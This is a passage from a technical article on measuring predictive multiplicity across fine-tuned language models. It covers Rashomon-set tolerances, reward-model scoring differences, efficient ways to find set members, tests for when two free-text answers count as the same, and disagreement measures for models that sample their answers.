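Hsu and Calmon advise basing the tolerance on a confidence interval, which gives a different tolerance for each criterion. With 500 prompts, a compliance rate of 94% has a 95% confidence interval of about two points either way, so the example uses a tolerance of two points. A win rate near 50% has a wider interval, about 4.4 points either way.

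The choice of reference model matters as much as the tolerance. Apicella and colleagues used the most accurate network in each pool. In one of their CIFAR-10 pools, where all sources of randomness varied, mean accuracy was 86.7% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If accuracy is normally distributed, the best of 100 runs should be about one point above the mean, so only about one run in ten would qualify under a tolerance of half a point. If the reference were an average run, about nine in ten would qualify.

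### Problems with reward scores

Reward models have a multiplicity problem of their own, which complicates using a reward score in place of accuracy. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023) showed that reward models can perform similarly on data like their training data and still give very different scores to the outputs of a language model trained to maximise their scores. Even choosing the highest-reward answer from several samples favoured answers that the reward models were more likely to score differently.

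*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten reward models built on the same small Gemma model and found that they scored the same answers differently. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied, so the models differed by more than a constant offset. Part of the difference could still be in scale, which would not change how the models rank answers. A tolerance of 0.10 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how widely a particular reward model's scores vary.

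A reward model's scores also depend on its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom". *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models have a slight but statistically significant preference for text from their own base model or its family. This preference should affect all the runs about equally if they share a base model, but it is a bigger problem for comparisons across base models.

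A cautious analyst would average several reward models and leave out any used to train the runs. Eisenstein and colleagues found that simple ensembling helped in training, and the same reasoning applies to scoring.

### Keeping selection and measurement apart

Using the same prompts to select models and to measure their disagreement removes some of the disagreement. Suppose the reference run complies with the specification on all 100 prompts and the tolerance is zero. Every run in the set must then comply on all 100, so the runs cannot disagree about compliance on those prompts, though they might fail on different prompts in the next 100. A looser tolerance weakens the effect, but the filter still removes runs whose failures happened to fall on the measured prompts. Selection has little effect on disagreements that the criterion ignores, such as which of two permitted drugs to recommend.

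Apicella and colleagues used the test set both to choose the members and to compute ambiguity. Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSE*, chose members on validation data and measured disagreement on separate test data. They criticise earlier work for using test data twice and warn that this may overstate diversity. For errors that the selection criterion counts, however, it should understate diversity, because the criterion limits those errors on the same inputs used to measure disagreement. Using separate prompts for selection and measurement avoids both biases.

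A drawback of using separate prompts for selection and measurement is that runs with matching scores on the selection prompts may not match on the measurement prompts. On a set of chest X-rays, the reference network of Eerlings and colleagues was 98% accurate on validation data but 91% accurate on test data. Reporting each member's score on the measurement prompts is also useful, as long as nobody uses those scores to drop runs.

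### What may differ between runs

Disagreement between training runs answers a different question depending on what the analyst changes.

| What changes | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| The seed for all random steps | Would repeating the same recipe have given a different answer? |
| Data order only | Does the answer depend on the order in which the model saw its examples? |
| Adapter initialization only | Does it depend on the random starting values of the added weights? |
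| Data subset | Would another sample of examples from the same source have given a different answer? |
| Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate | Would another reasonable configuration have given a different answer? |
| Pretraining seed | Would the answer survive a fresh pretraining of the base model? |

Ganesh and colleagues sort developers' choices into intentional ones, made with an understanding of their effects, conventional ones, made out of habit or convenience, and arbitrary ones. A seed is arbitrary. A learning rate is mostly conventional if it was copied from a tutorial, and intentional if it was chosen to preserve the base model's refusals. When models disagree across seeds, the answer depended on something nobody had a reason to choose, whereas disagreement across learning rates may partly reflect a decision that someone could defend.

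When Apicella and colleagues varied initialization, data order and dropout together, the results on tabular data closely followed those for initialization alone. This may not hold for fine-tuning, because their networks started from entirely random weights, while fine-tuned language models start from the same pretrained weights and differ only in what the fine-tuning recipe adds. LoRA adds small adapters, which usually have no effect on the output when training begins.

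Changing the data subset changes the training recipe instead of repeating it. Singh and Castillo list variation in the training data as a source of arbitrariness in addition to multiplicity within a Rashomon set. Researchers can combine the two by training on different subsets and keeping only the runs that meet the criterion.

Pretraining seeds take the most compute to vary, but they can matter. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the seed used to pretrain the reward model heavily influenced the language models later trained with it. A recipe that includes a reward model therefore has another component to hold fixed or vary. Swapping the reward model may also change the quality of the runs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that different language models did best with different reward models, and that a more accurate reward model could produce worse results within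 a given amount of training.

### Why models from different developers are a separate case

Models from different developers do not form a Rashomon set in the usual sense, because they do not come from one stated class of models. Their data, architecture and training goals differ, often on purpose. If one developer trains its model to discuss drug doses and another trains its model to refuse, the models disagree because their developers chose different policies, even if both models score equally on a benchmark.

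Some of these differences are also so consistent that retraining with a new seed would probably not reverse them. Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma models in 21 pairings of different sizes, and in every pairing the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" over "Love" relative to the Gemma model.

The broader definition from Ganesh and colleagues does not require models to belong to the same class, so a hospital choosing between two commercial models could treat them as one set if both met its criteria. Disagreement between them would show that the choice of supplier matters, but not how much either model's answers depend on chance in training.

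### The share of runs that pass

The Rashomon ratio is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole model class, but for a neural network the class has no natural size. The weights can take any real value, so the class has infinite volume unless someone bounds them, and the ratio then depends on the bounds. If all the good models already lie within the bounds, doubling the range allowed for each of $d$ weights divides the ratio by $2^d$, and even a small adapter can have a million weights.

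Even with fixed bounds, volume depends on how one writes the parameters. Suppose a class has one parameter $w$ between 0 and 1, and a model is good whenever $w \le 0.25$. The ratio is 1/4. If we write $w = v^2$, with $v$ also between 0 and 1, the models are the same, but the good ones have $v \le 0.5$, so the ratio is 1/2. Neural networks allow many such rewritings. In a network with the common ReLU activation, multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves every output unchanged.

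A usable substitute is the share of runs of a stated recipe that pass the criterion. For $K$ runs,

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[h_k \in S_\epsilon]$$

The share of training runs that pass estimates the probability that the recipe produces an acceptable model. According to Heilmann and colleagues, the most common way to collect acceptable models is to retrain from random starting points and reject the models that fail until enough have passed. Anyone using this method can calculate the share by also recording the rejections. Counting can also estimate how often acceptable models show a particular behavior. If 32 of 40 runs pass and 8 of those 32 recommend ibuprofen to a pregnant patient, the pass rate is 80% and the behavior appears in 25% of acceptable runs. The precision of these estimates depends on the number of runs.

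The ratio weights models by volume, while the share weights them by how often training reaches them, and training is a search for good models. Hsu and Calmon's estimates of the ratio for neural networks were almost all zero, but on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, nearly all of Apicella and colleagues' networks passed even at small tolerances. A high share is therefore little evidence that good models are common in the class. Semenova and colleagues infer from a large ratio that a simple model exists, but a high share does not support that inference. The share also changes with the training recipe, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the recipe.

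### Cheaper ways to find members

Retraining a language model dozens of times takes a lot of compute, and two methods are designed to produce many models from one. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) applies dropout after training, either by switching off randomly selected weights or by multiplying the weights by random noise. Each random draw counts as a new model and joins the set if its loss stays within the tolerance.

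For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, the paper bounds the chance that a draw qualifies. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the chance is at least

$$1 - (1+\lambda)\frac{pM}{\epsilon}$$

where $p$ is the dropout rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, $M$ is an upper limit on the sum of squared weights and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. With $p = 0.01$, $\lambda = 1$, $M = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, at least 90% of draws qualify. The paper also proves a bound for multilayer networks with Gaussian noise of variance $\alpha$, but that one contains the factor $(m\alpha+1)^K - 1$, where $m$ is the width of the widest layer and $K$ is the number of layers. For a network 4,096 units wide and 32 layers deep, with $\alpha = 0.01$, the factor is about $10^{52}$. Even if the theorem covered language models, it would guarantee nothing useful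 at that size.

The experiments are more encouraging, at least for small networks. On six tabular datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, dropout was 29 to 306 times faster than retraining at producing models, and it mostly found more multiplicity at the same loss tolerance. Retraining found almost no ambiguity on two of the datasets. Hsu and Calmon's search, which adjusts the weights to change particular predictions, found more multiplicity than dropout but took over 1,000 times as long.

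DIVERSE deliberately searches for models that disagree. It keeps the trained weights fixed and inserts layers that rescale and shift the network's internal activations. A short list of numbers, $z$, controls all these layers, and setting $z$ to zero recovers the original network. An evolutionary algorithm tries values of $z$, then tries new ones near those that changed many predictions without changing the loss much. Only candidates that stay within the tolerance on validation data enter the set.

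Eerlings and colleagues tested DIVERSE on three image datasets. For 162 candidate models on CIFAR-10, retraining took 3 hours 17 minutes, DIVERSE 2 minutes 11 seconds and dropout 1 minute 58 seconds. DIVERSE found more multiplicity than dropout on CIFAR-10, but retraining found the most in the majority of comparisons across the three datasets. When $z$ had 16 or more numbers, DIVERSE found no acceptable models on the two harder datasets. This was a failure of the search and is not evidence of how many good models exist. The share of DIVERSE candidates that pass, which Eerlings and colleagues call the Rashomon ratio, therefore should not be used to estimate how often trained models would pass.

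The two studies do not show that either method can replace retraining. Dropout did better than retraining on small tabular problems but mostly did worse on images. According to the dropout paper, the method may find only models close to the trained one when the model class is very large, and a possible remedy is to retrain a few times and apply dropout to each result. Neither study tested models that write text, although Eerlings and colleagues ran a small preliminary experiment on an image model that uses the transformer architecture, as language models do.

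Both methods can provide a lower bound on ambiguity, as an ordinary pool of trained models can. They cannot estimate how often two ordinary training runs would disagree, because neither method draws models the way training does, and DIVERSE searches for models that disagree. Before relying on a shortcut, an analyst could retrain a handful of models and check whether they disagree on the same prompts as the models the shortcut produced.

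### Varying the decoding settings

Another way to avoid retraining is to keep the model fixed and vary the settings that control how it picks tokens. Long (2026), in *Embracing Ambiguity*, calls the settings that give nearly the lowest risk of harmful output a decoding Rashomon set. Here $x$ is a list of decoding settings instead of an input. It might contain the temperature, a repetition penalty and top-p, which restricts the choice to the most probable tokens that together reach a total probability of $p$. If $R(x)$ is the risk at those settings and $R^\star$ is the lowest risk or another baseline, the set is

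$$R_\epsilon = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : R(x) \le R^\star + \epsilon\}$$

The risk can be average harm, the gap in harm rates between the best and worst treated demographic groups, or conditional value at risk, the average harm among the worst outcomes (such as the worst 5%). Long's printed formula for conditional value at risk takes the average over the worst outcomes and then also divides by their share, which would make the result 20 times too large at the 5% level. The verbal description matches the standard definition.

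Long measures the size of the set by its safe volume, the proportion of all allowed settings that belong to it:

$$\mathrm{Vol}_\epsilon = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(R_\epsilon)}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{X})}$$

This is a Rashomon ratio with a finite denominator, because it covers only a few settings with stated ranges. The ratio still depends on the scale used for each setting. If temperatures from 0 to 0.5 are safe out of a range from 0 to 1, the safe volume is 1/2, but it is 1/4 if temperature is squared first. Long also lists on/off settings such as refusal filters, which have no length and would need a different measure.

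The disagreement index is

$$\mathrm{Disagree}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_s\big(R_s(x)\big)$$

where $s$ ranges over stakeholders, such as groups of users or content moderators. Long defines $R_s$ as an average over each stakeholder's preferred settings, which leaves no $x$ to vary. The index makes sense if $R_s(x)$ is the expected harm at fixed settings, averaged over the prompts that stakeholder $s$ cares about. If three groups face expected harms of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11 at some setting, the index is 0.0014.

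So the index does not measure whether the model's answers conflict. Two settings could produce opposite medical advice and be equally harmless by Long's criterion. A setting that made the model refuse everything could also be in the set, because the criterion covers risk but not usefulness. To measure predictive multiplicity, one would add a usefulness criterion and compare the answers that different settings in the set produce. This measure would build directly on Long's definition and would be similar to prompt multiplicity, with settings in place of prompts.

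Testing every combination of settings would be slow, so Long starts with evenly spread combinations and uses a neural network to choose more where the risk is uncertain or close to a threshold. A statistical model that allows for several kinds of harmful behavior then estimates the risk across all settings. Long reports that in a synthetic test with two settings and three kinds of harm, this model recovered the true Rashomon set, while a smoother statistical model missed the separate kinds of harm. Choosing the settings adaptively reduced the number of evaluations by 40%.

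The second experiment tested an open language model on two sets of prompts for toxicity and bias. Long gives Llama-2 as an example but doesn't specify which model was used. Long varied temperature, top-p and the repetition penalty, sampled ten answers per prompt, scored them with an automatic toxicity detector and simulated three groups of stakeholders. Average toxicity was low at many settings, but the worst outcomes were much worse at high temperature and low top-p, and the safe volume shrank when the criterion included them. The sensitive group had a smaller Rashomon set than the lenient one.

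Long gives no numbers for the safe volumes or the disagreement index, so readers can't tell how large these effects were. Also, with only ten answers per prompt, the worst 5% for a single prompt would be half an answer, so any estimate of it has to come from pooling prompts or from the statistical model's assumptions.

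## Deciding when two free-text answers count as the same

A sameness test is a rule for deciding whether two free-text answers count as the same output. It sorts answers into meaning classes, which can replace a classifier's labels in the classical formulas. Different tests can give very different results for the same answers.

Suppose a tenant asks: "My landlord still hasn't returned my deposit two months after I moved out. What should I do?" Five fine-tuned models each give one fixed answer:

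- A: "Write to your landlord and ask for the deposit back."
- B: "Ask for the deposit back in a letter to your landlord."
- C: "Write to your landlord, ask for the deposit back and set a deadline of 14 days."
- D: "Write to your landlord and ask for the deposit back. Enclose photos of the flat, quote the lease and keep a copy."
- E: "Don't write to your landlord and ask for the deposit back. File a small claim."

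The table shows the results of six tests on these answers, ordered roughly from finest to coarsest. The last column gives pairwise disagreement, here the share of the ten pairs whose two answers fall into different classes. The embedding result is assumed, because the actual result depends on the embedding model and the threshold.

| Test | Two answers are the same if | Classes | Pairwise disagreement |
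|---|---|---|---|
| Identical strings | every character matches | A / B / C / D / E | 10/10 |
| Embedding similarity | their embeddings are close enough | A, B, C, E / D | 4/10 |
| Entailment in both directions | each implies the other | A, B / C / D / E | 9/10 |
| Shared claims | at least half of all their claims appear in both | A, B, C / D / E | 7/10 |
| Recommended action | they recommend the same main step | A, B, C, D / E | 4/10 |
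| Behavioral scale | both encourage the tenant to pursue the money, or both to drop it | A, B, C, D, E | 0/10 |

### Strings and embeddings

Comparing strings takes almost no computation, but it counts A and B as different answers even though they differ only in wording. It works best for answers that have only one natural form, such as whole numbers.

An embedding test computes the cosine of the angle between two answers' embeddings, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Answers count as the same if the cosine is above a threshold the analyst chooses. The test takes little compute even for thousands of answers, since each answer needs only one pass through the embedding model. It typically errs by counting answers as the same when they share a topic but give different advice. For example, E repeats almost every word of A but recommends the opposite.

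Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, checked embeddings against human judgement by showing 105 pairs of answers to 11 people, who marked each pair as meaningfully different or not. Embedding distance had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the majority verdict (the paper's introduction gives 0.81), but only 0.43 for questions with a single correct answer. This may be because different answers to such questions can share most of their wording. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked which project won a software award in 2014 names Apache Hadoop in one answer and the Eclipse Project in another, in nearly identical sentences.

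### Entailment in both directions

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. Their procedure puts the question before each answer, because "Paris" alone implies nothing about the capital of France. The language model DeBERTa-large, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained for this task, then labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The procedure repeats the check with the answers swapped and puts them in the same class only if both labels are entailment.

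C entails A, because anyone who follows C also does what A recommends. A does not entail C, because A sets no deadline, so the test separates them. Unwanted classes typically come from extra detail. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when a satellite broadcaster launched its digital service. The test treated answers with the exact day as different from answers with only the year, although the distinction probably didn't matter to the person asking.

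Forty answers make 780 pairs, and each pair needs two checks. Kuhn and colleagues reduced the number of checks by comparing each new answer only with the first member of each existing class. This avoids many checks when there are few classes. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten answers from one model formed 1.9 classes on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

To check the verdicts, Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 examples from each of two question-answering datasets. The test was right on 92.7% of the TriviaQA examples and about 95% of those from CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. In a check of 100 verdicts at a sampling temperature of 1.5, its accuracy fell to 61% because many of the answers were nonsense. Farquhar and colleagues later replaced DeBERTa with GPT-3.5, whose verdicts they had found to agree well with those of human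 raters.

These checks used short factual answers, and advice is harder to compare. Farquhar and colleagues' sentence-length answers averaged 96 characters, while many answers to requests for advice run to several paragraphs. Advice also often comes as instructions, which are neither true nor false and so cannot strictly entail anything. Rewriting each instruction as a statement solves that problem, so "write to your landlord" becomes "the tenant should write to the landlord".

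Some sentences also have two meanings, so the verdict depends on the reading. "Ask for the deposit back in two weeks" could mean asking now and allowing two weeks for payment, or waiting two weeks before asking. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had nine people label the entailment relation in sentence pairs that each contained an ambiguous sentence. Agreement was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers replaced the ambiguous sentence with a version that had only one reading. They chose the pairs for their ambiguity, so the figures do not show how common the problem is in ordinary answers. The rise in agreement suggests rewriting an ambiguous answer once for each reading and reporting whether the verdict changes.

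Kuhn and colleagues designed the entailment test to measure uncertainty within one model. Their measure, semantic entropy, adds up the probabilities of all answers in a meaning class $c$ and computes how evenly the total spreads over the classes:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. Treating the three strings as separate outputs gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects the model's uncertainty about the capital. If the probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each class of equivalent answers can replace them.

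In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, averaged over 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one 79% of the time, against 69% for entropy over strings. This is good evidence that the classes reflect meaning, but weaker evidence that individual verdicts are correct. Entropy can still rank questions well when the test puts some answers in the wrong class, whereas one wrong verdict can change ambiguity.

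Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, replace the two yes-or-no verdicts with a score, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions:

$$E(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{entail}(a, b) + \mathrm{entail}(b, a)\big)$$

Two answers count as the same if their score, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions, reaches a threshold. The analyst can raise or lower the threshold to make the groups finer or coarser, but averaging can let a high probability in one direction offset a low one in the other. If C entails A with probability 0.98 and A entails C with probability 0.10, the score is 0.54, so a threshold of 0.5 would merge answers that the original test separates.

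### Claims, actions and behavioral scales

Long answers often agree on some points and differ on others, so a single judgment on the whole text loses information. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split each biography into factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and they used the entailment test to compare those answers with the original claim.

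A method for finding doubtful claims in one text can be adapted to compare two models' answers by matching their claims. In the tenant example, A and C share two of three claims, so a rule that requires half counts them as the same. A and D share only two of five, so it counts them as different. The number of comparisons depends on the length of the answers. After a language model has extracted the claims, two answers with five claims each need 25 comparisons, or 50 entailment checks, because each pair is checked in both directions. Errors typically come from giving every claim equal weight. For example, two answers about a drug could count as the same because they share nine of ten claims, even though they differ on the dose.

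A test that compares only the recommended actions avoids this. A judge model reads each answer, writes down the main step it recommends, and compares the steps. A, B, C and D all recommend a written request, while E recommends going to court. This needs one reading per answer plus short comparisons. Mistakes come from answers that list several options without choosing one, and from answers that attach conditions to their recommendation. "File a claim" and "file a claim if the landlord ignores your letter" could end up in the same class, although a tenant who has not yet written would do different things depending on which answer they followed.

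A behavioral scale classifies each answer once, using fixed categories for how the model behaves towards the person, such as whether it encourages or discourages a plan. All five models encourage the tenant to pursue the money, so the scale puts them in one class and hides the conflict between advice to send a letter and advice to sue. That would suit an analyst checking whether some training runs produce a model that discourages people from pursuing their rights, but it wouldn't help the tenant decide what to do.

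### Why "roughly the same" does not produce classes

A sameness test sorts answers into well-defined classes only if it is an equivalence relation. It must match every answer with itself (reflexivity), give the same verdict whichever answer comes first (symmetry), and match any two answers that both match a third (transitivity). Equality between labels and exact string matching meet all three requirements, as does two-way entailment if every verdict is correct.

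The wording of the test can easily break symmetry. Jain and colleagues asked judge models whether a user who had seen one response would find the other redundant. A tenant who has read C learns nothing from A, but one who has read A learns from C that setting a deadline is a good idea. The verdict could therefore depend on which answer the judge treats as read first.

Transitivity fails for any test that tolerates small differences, because small differences add up. Suppose three models tell the tenant to give the landlord 7, 10 and 14 days to pay, and the test treats deadlines as the same if they are at most four days apart. Then 7 matches 10 and 10 matches 14, but 7 does not match 14. Greedy clustering, the method that compares each new answer with the first member of each class, gives a different result for each of these orders:

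| Order in which the answers arrive | Classes |
|---|---|
| 7, 10, 14 | 7 and 10 / 14 |
| 14, 10, 7 | 7 / 10 and 14 |
| 10, 7, 14 | 7, 10 and 14 |

If the reference model's answer is 14 days, the model that says 10 days conflicts with it under the first comparison order but not under the other two. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their classes might depend on the order of comparison. When they inspected the results, the verdicts were usually clear-cut and they saw no problem. Order is probably more likely to matter for advice than for trivia, because recommendations often differ by degree.

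Jain and colleagues avoid the dependence on order by linking every pair of answers that count as the same under the test and treating each connected group as one class. All three deadlines then form one class, whatever the order. But there is no limit to how long a chain of linked answers can become. If other models recommended 18, 22 and 26 days, the class would contain both 7 and 26.

Complete-link clustering prevents such chains by allowing a class only if every pair in it passes the test. It usually starts by merging the most similar answers, which here gives one class with 7 and 10 and another with 14. The result no longer depends on the order of the answers unless two pairs are equally similar, but the method requires comparing every pair. It also has to separate 10 from 14, even though that pair passes the test.

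Using fixed categories guarantees transitivity, because two answers count as the same exactly when they have the same label. For example, the analyst could decide before reading any answers to sort the deadlines into "under two weeks" and "two weeks or more". This takes one judgement per answer. The drawback is the sharp boundary, which separates deadlines of 13 and 14 days but groups 14 days with 60.

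Graded similarity does without classes altogether. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as it separates "apple" from "house". They put the similarities between sampled answers into a matrix $K$, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and compute

$$KLE(x) = -\mathrm{Tr}[K \log K] = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

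where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix. For two answers with similarity $s$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 0.69 if $s$ is 0, 0.33 if $s$ is 0.8 and 0 if $s$ is 1. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure. The matrix calculation adds little to the cost of the entailment checks, which the method still needs for every pair.

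Similarity needs a careful definition when the answers are advice. Nikitin and colleagues allow it to include any kind of relatedness, even between opposites, which could make "pay now" and "don't pay now" look like near agreement. Their method also has settings that control how far similarity spreads between answers, and at some values the entropy quickly falls to zero. The analyst therefore still has to decide how finely to distinguish answers when choosing these settings.

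Kernel language entropy measures how spread out a collection of answers is and does not count conflicts. To measure pairwise disagreement with graded similarity $s$, an analyst could average $1-s$ over all pairs of models, which directly adapts the classical formula. Ambiguity and discrepancy do not strictly need classes either, since the analyst can test whether each model's answer is the same as the reference model's.

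Without transitivity, however, the two versions of ambiguity can differ. If the reference answer is 10 days, neither 7 nor 14 conflicts with it, so ambiguity on this question is 0. If disagreement between any two members counts, ambiguity is 1, because 7 and 14 conflict. A report that uses a tolerant test has to state which version of ambiguity it uses.

### Finer classes give higher scores

When each model gives one fixed answer, splitting meaning classes further can raise ambiguity and discrepancy but never lower them. Let $c_i^{\text{coarse}}(h)$ and $c_i^{\text{fine}}(h)$ be the conflict indicator from the classical formulas, which is 1 when model $h$ disagrees with the reference model on question $i$, computed with the coarse and the fine classes. Each fine class lies inside one coarse class, so two answers in different coarse classes must also be in different fine classes. Therefore

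$$c_i^{\text{coarse}}(h) \le c_i^{\text{fine}}(h) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } h$$

Taking a maximum or an average on both sides preserves the inequality, and ambiguity and discrepancy consist only of these two operations:

$$\alpha^{\text{coarse}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_h c_i^{\text{coarse}}(h) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_h c_i^{\text{fine}}(h) = \alpha^{\text{fine}}$$

$$\delta^{\text{coarse}} = \max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i^{\text{coarse}}(h) \le \max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i^{\text{fine}}(h) = \delta^{\text{fine}}$$

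The same argument applies to pairwise disagreement. If all answers form one class, every score is 0. If only identical strings count as the same, ambiguity and discrepancy approach 1 for longer answers, because two models rarely write the same paragraph. A reader therefore can't interpret an ambiguity of 40% without knowing which sameness test produced it.

The proof assumes a fixed Rashomon set, but the set may change if the analyst also changes how answers are graded. Kuhn and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 50.6% on TriviaQA when they accepted answers that overlapped enough with the reference text, and 39.4% when they required an exact match. The analyst should therefore keep the selection criterion fixed while varying the sameness test.

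The proof also requires one set of classes to be a subdivision of the other. In the tenant example, neither the embedding classes nor the action classes meet this condition. The embedding test separates D, which adds practical tips, while the action test separates E, which recommends a lawsuit. Both tests give a pairwise disagreement of 4/10, so two tests can give the same score even when they differ on which answers conflict.

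### Choosing a test for the task

Jain and colleagues argue that what counts as a meaningful difference depends on the task. They define eight kinds of task, each with its own standard. They were studying how to get more varied answers from a single model, but they suggest the standards may also apply to comparisons between models.

One definition for mathematics counts two solutions as different if they use different strategies, such as rewriting $2^8 = 4^x$ with a common base or taking logarithms of both sides. It assumes that the final answers match. This assumption is a problem for measuring predictive multiplicity, because two models could use the same strategy and get different results, yet their answers would count as the same. The comparison should start with the final results. Strategy also matters if the reader is a student who wants to learn a method.

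For advice, they count two answers as the same if both express the same viewpoint, even in different words. For example, when a parent asks for a single name for a son, "Kabir" and "Rohan" count as different answers. A practical question like the tenant's could also fall under their category for open-ended problem solving, where both the answer and the strategy must match. C and D might count as the same under the viewpoint standard but not under this one. The analyst should therefore assign the task type by hand. Three commercial language models assigned the right type to 82% to 86% of prompts, and two smaller open models did so for 46% and 56%.

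Two pieces of fiction count as different if their main creative elements differ, such as tone, genre, point of view, theme or structure. People find this harder to judge. The human labels matched 74% of the time for creative writing and 92% for advice.

Judge models that received these definitions agreed with people better than general measures did. Over all pairs, the three judges had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority verdict, compared with 0.60 for a classifier that applied one idea of meaningful difference to every task. On fiction, however, embeddings reached 0.79 and did better than two of the three judges. All three judges matched the majority perfectly on advice, but there were only 15 advice pairs. Jain and colleagues left mathematics out of this comparison because several labellers could not follow the solutions.

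A redundancy standard suits a user who wants several ideas, but predictive multiplicity concerns someone who gets one answer and might have received another. Two answers should count as the same if the person they affect would be indifferent between them. That person is not always the one typing, for example when a parent asks about a child's medicine. Someone who asks for a random number from 1 to 100 and gets 42 would not find 87 redundant, but would probably have been just as happy with it. This standard does not settle whether a difference that people do care about is also a problem.

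Indifference can also fail to be transitive, as in the deadline example. The analyst can identify which differences would change what happens to the person, turn those into fixed categories, and write them down before comparing any models. For the tenant, the categories might be a written request, a lawsuit and giving up, and the analyst could separately record whether the answer sets a deadline.

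People can still reasonably disagree about where to draw these lines, so a report should give results for at least two groupings of the answers, one finer than the other, preferably with the finer classes nested inside the coarser ones. Suppose ambiguity is 70% under two-way entailment and 12% for the recommended action. If every answer recommends exactly one action, the choice of model changes what the person is told to do on 12% of the questions and changes only the details on another 58%.

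## Redefining the measures for models that sample their answers

A sameness test sorts free-text answers into meaning classes, but a model that samples its answers can give answers in different classes to the same prompt. To adapt the classical formulas, an analyst can replace each model's label with a probability distribution over classes. Let $p_h(c \mid x)$ be the probability that an answer sampled from model $h$ on prompt $x$ falls in class $c$. The share of sampled answers that fall in $c$ estimates this probability.

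For example, suppose two fine-tuned models answer the tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit. The first recommends a letter in 90% of its answers and a small claim in 10%. The second recommends a letter in 40% and a small claim in 60%. Neither model has a single label, but we can compare the two distributions.

### Why simpler comparisons fail

The simplest method, sampling one answer from each model and checking whether the two match, can count sampling randomness as disagreement between models. Suppose two identical models each split their answers 70/30 between two classes. Their sampled answers fall in different classes with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the measured disagreement is 42%, although swapping the models would change nothing. Adding prompts does not help, because 42% is the expected value. Ambiguity is inflated even more. With ten identical 70/30 models and one answer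 from each, at least one answer differs from the reference model's about 97% of the time.

Comparing each model's most likely class removes the sampling noise but, like cut-offs in classification, treats a 51/49 model and a 49/51 model as being in full conflict. Experiments by Hsu and Calmon suggest that this effect is large. Among neural networks with similar losses, ambiguity reached 38% on the COMPAS recidivism data and 50% on a dataset of US high-school students. Hsu and Calmon attribute these high figures to networks that gave similar scores to both classes for most people.

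Comparing models by their most likely class can also cause the opposite error, which is to miss a real difference. If one model recommends a small claim 49% of the time and another does so 1% of the time, both have the same most likely class, though their sampled answers will often differ. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* gives an example of two classifiers that make the same yes-or-no predictions but assign the same person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%.

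Setting the temperature to zero does not reveal the most likely class either. Suppose 60% of a model's answers recommend a letter, but they open in many ways, while the 40% that recommend a claim all begin with "File". At temperature zero, the model then starts with "File", the most probable first token, and recommends a claim every time. Testing at temperature zero makes sense if the model will be used that way, but the result is weak evidence of its behavior at other settings.

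### Excess disagreement

A better comparison subtracts the disagreement that sampling alone produces. Write $p_c$ and $q_c$ for the probabilities that two models give to class $c$. One answer from each model will differ in meaning with probability

$$B = 1 - \sum_c p_c q_c$$

Two answers from the same model will differ with probability

$$W_p = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad W_q = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

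Excess disagreement is the between-model figure minus the average of the two within-model figures. The ones cancel, and the remaining terms form a square:

$$E = B - \frac{W_p + W_q}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c^2 - \sum_c p_c q_c = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c (p_c - q_c)^2$$

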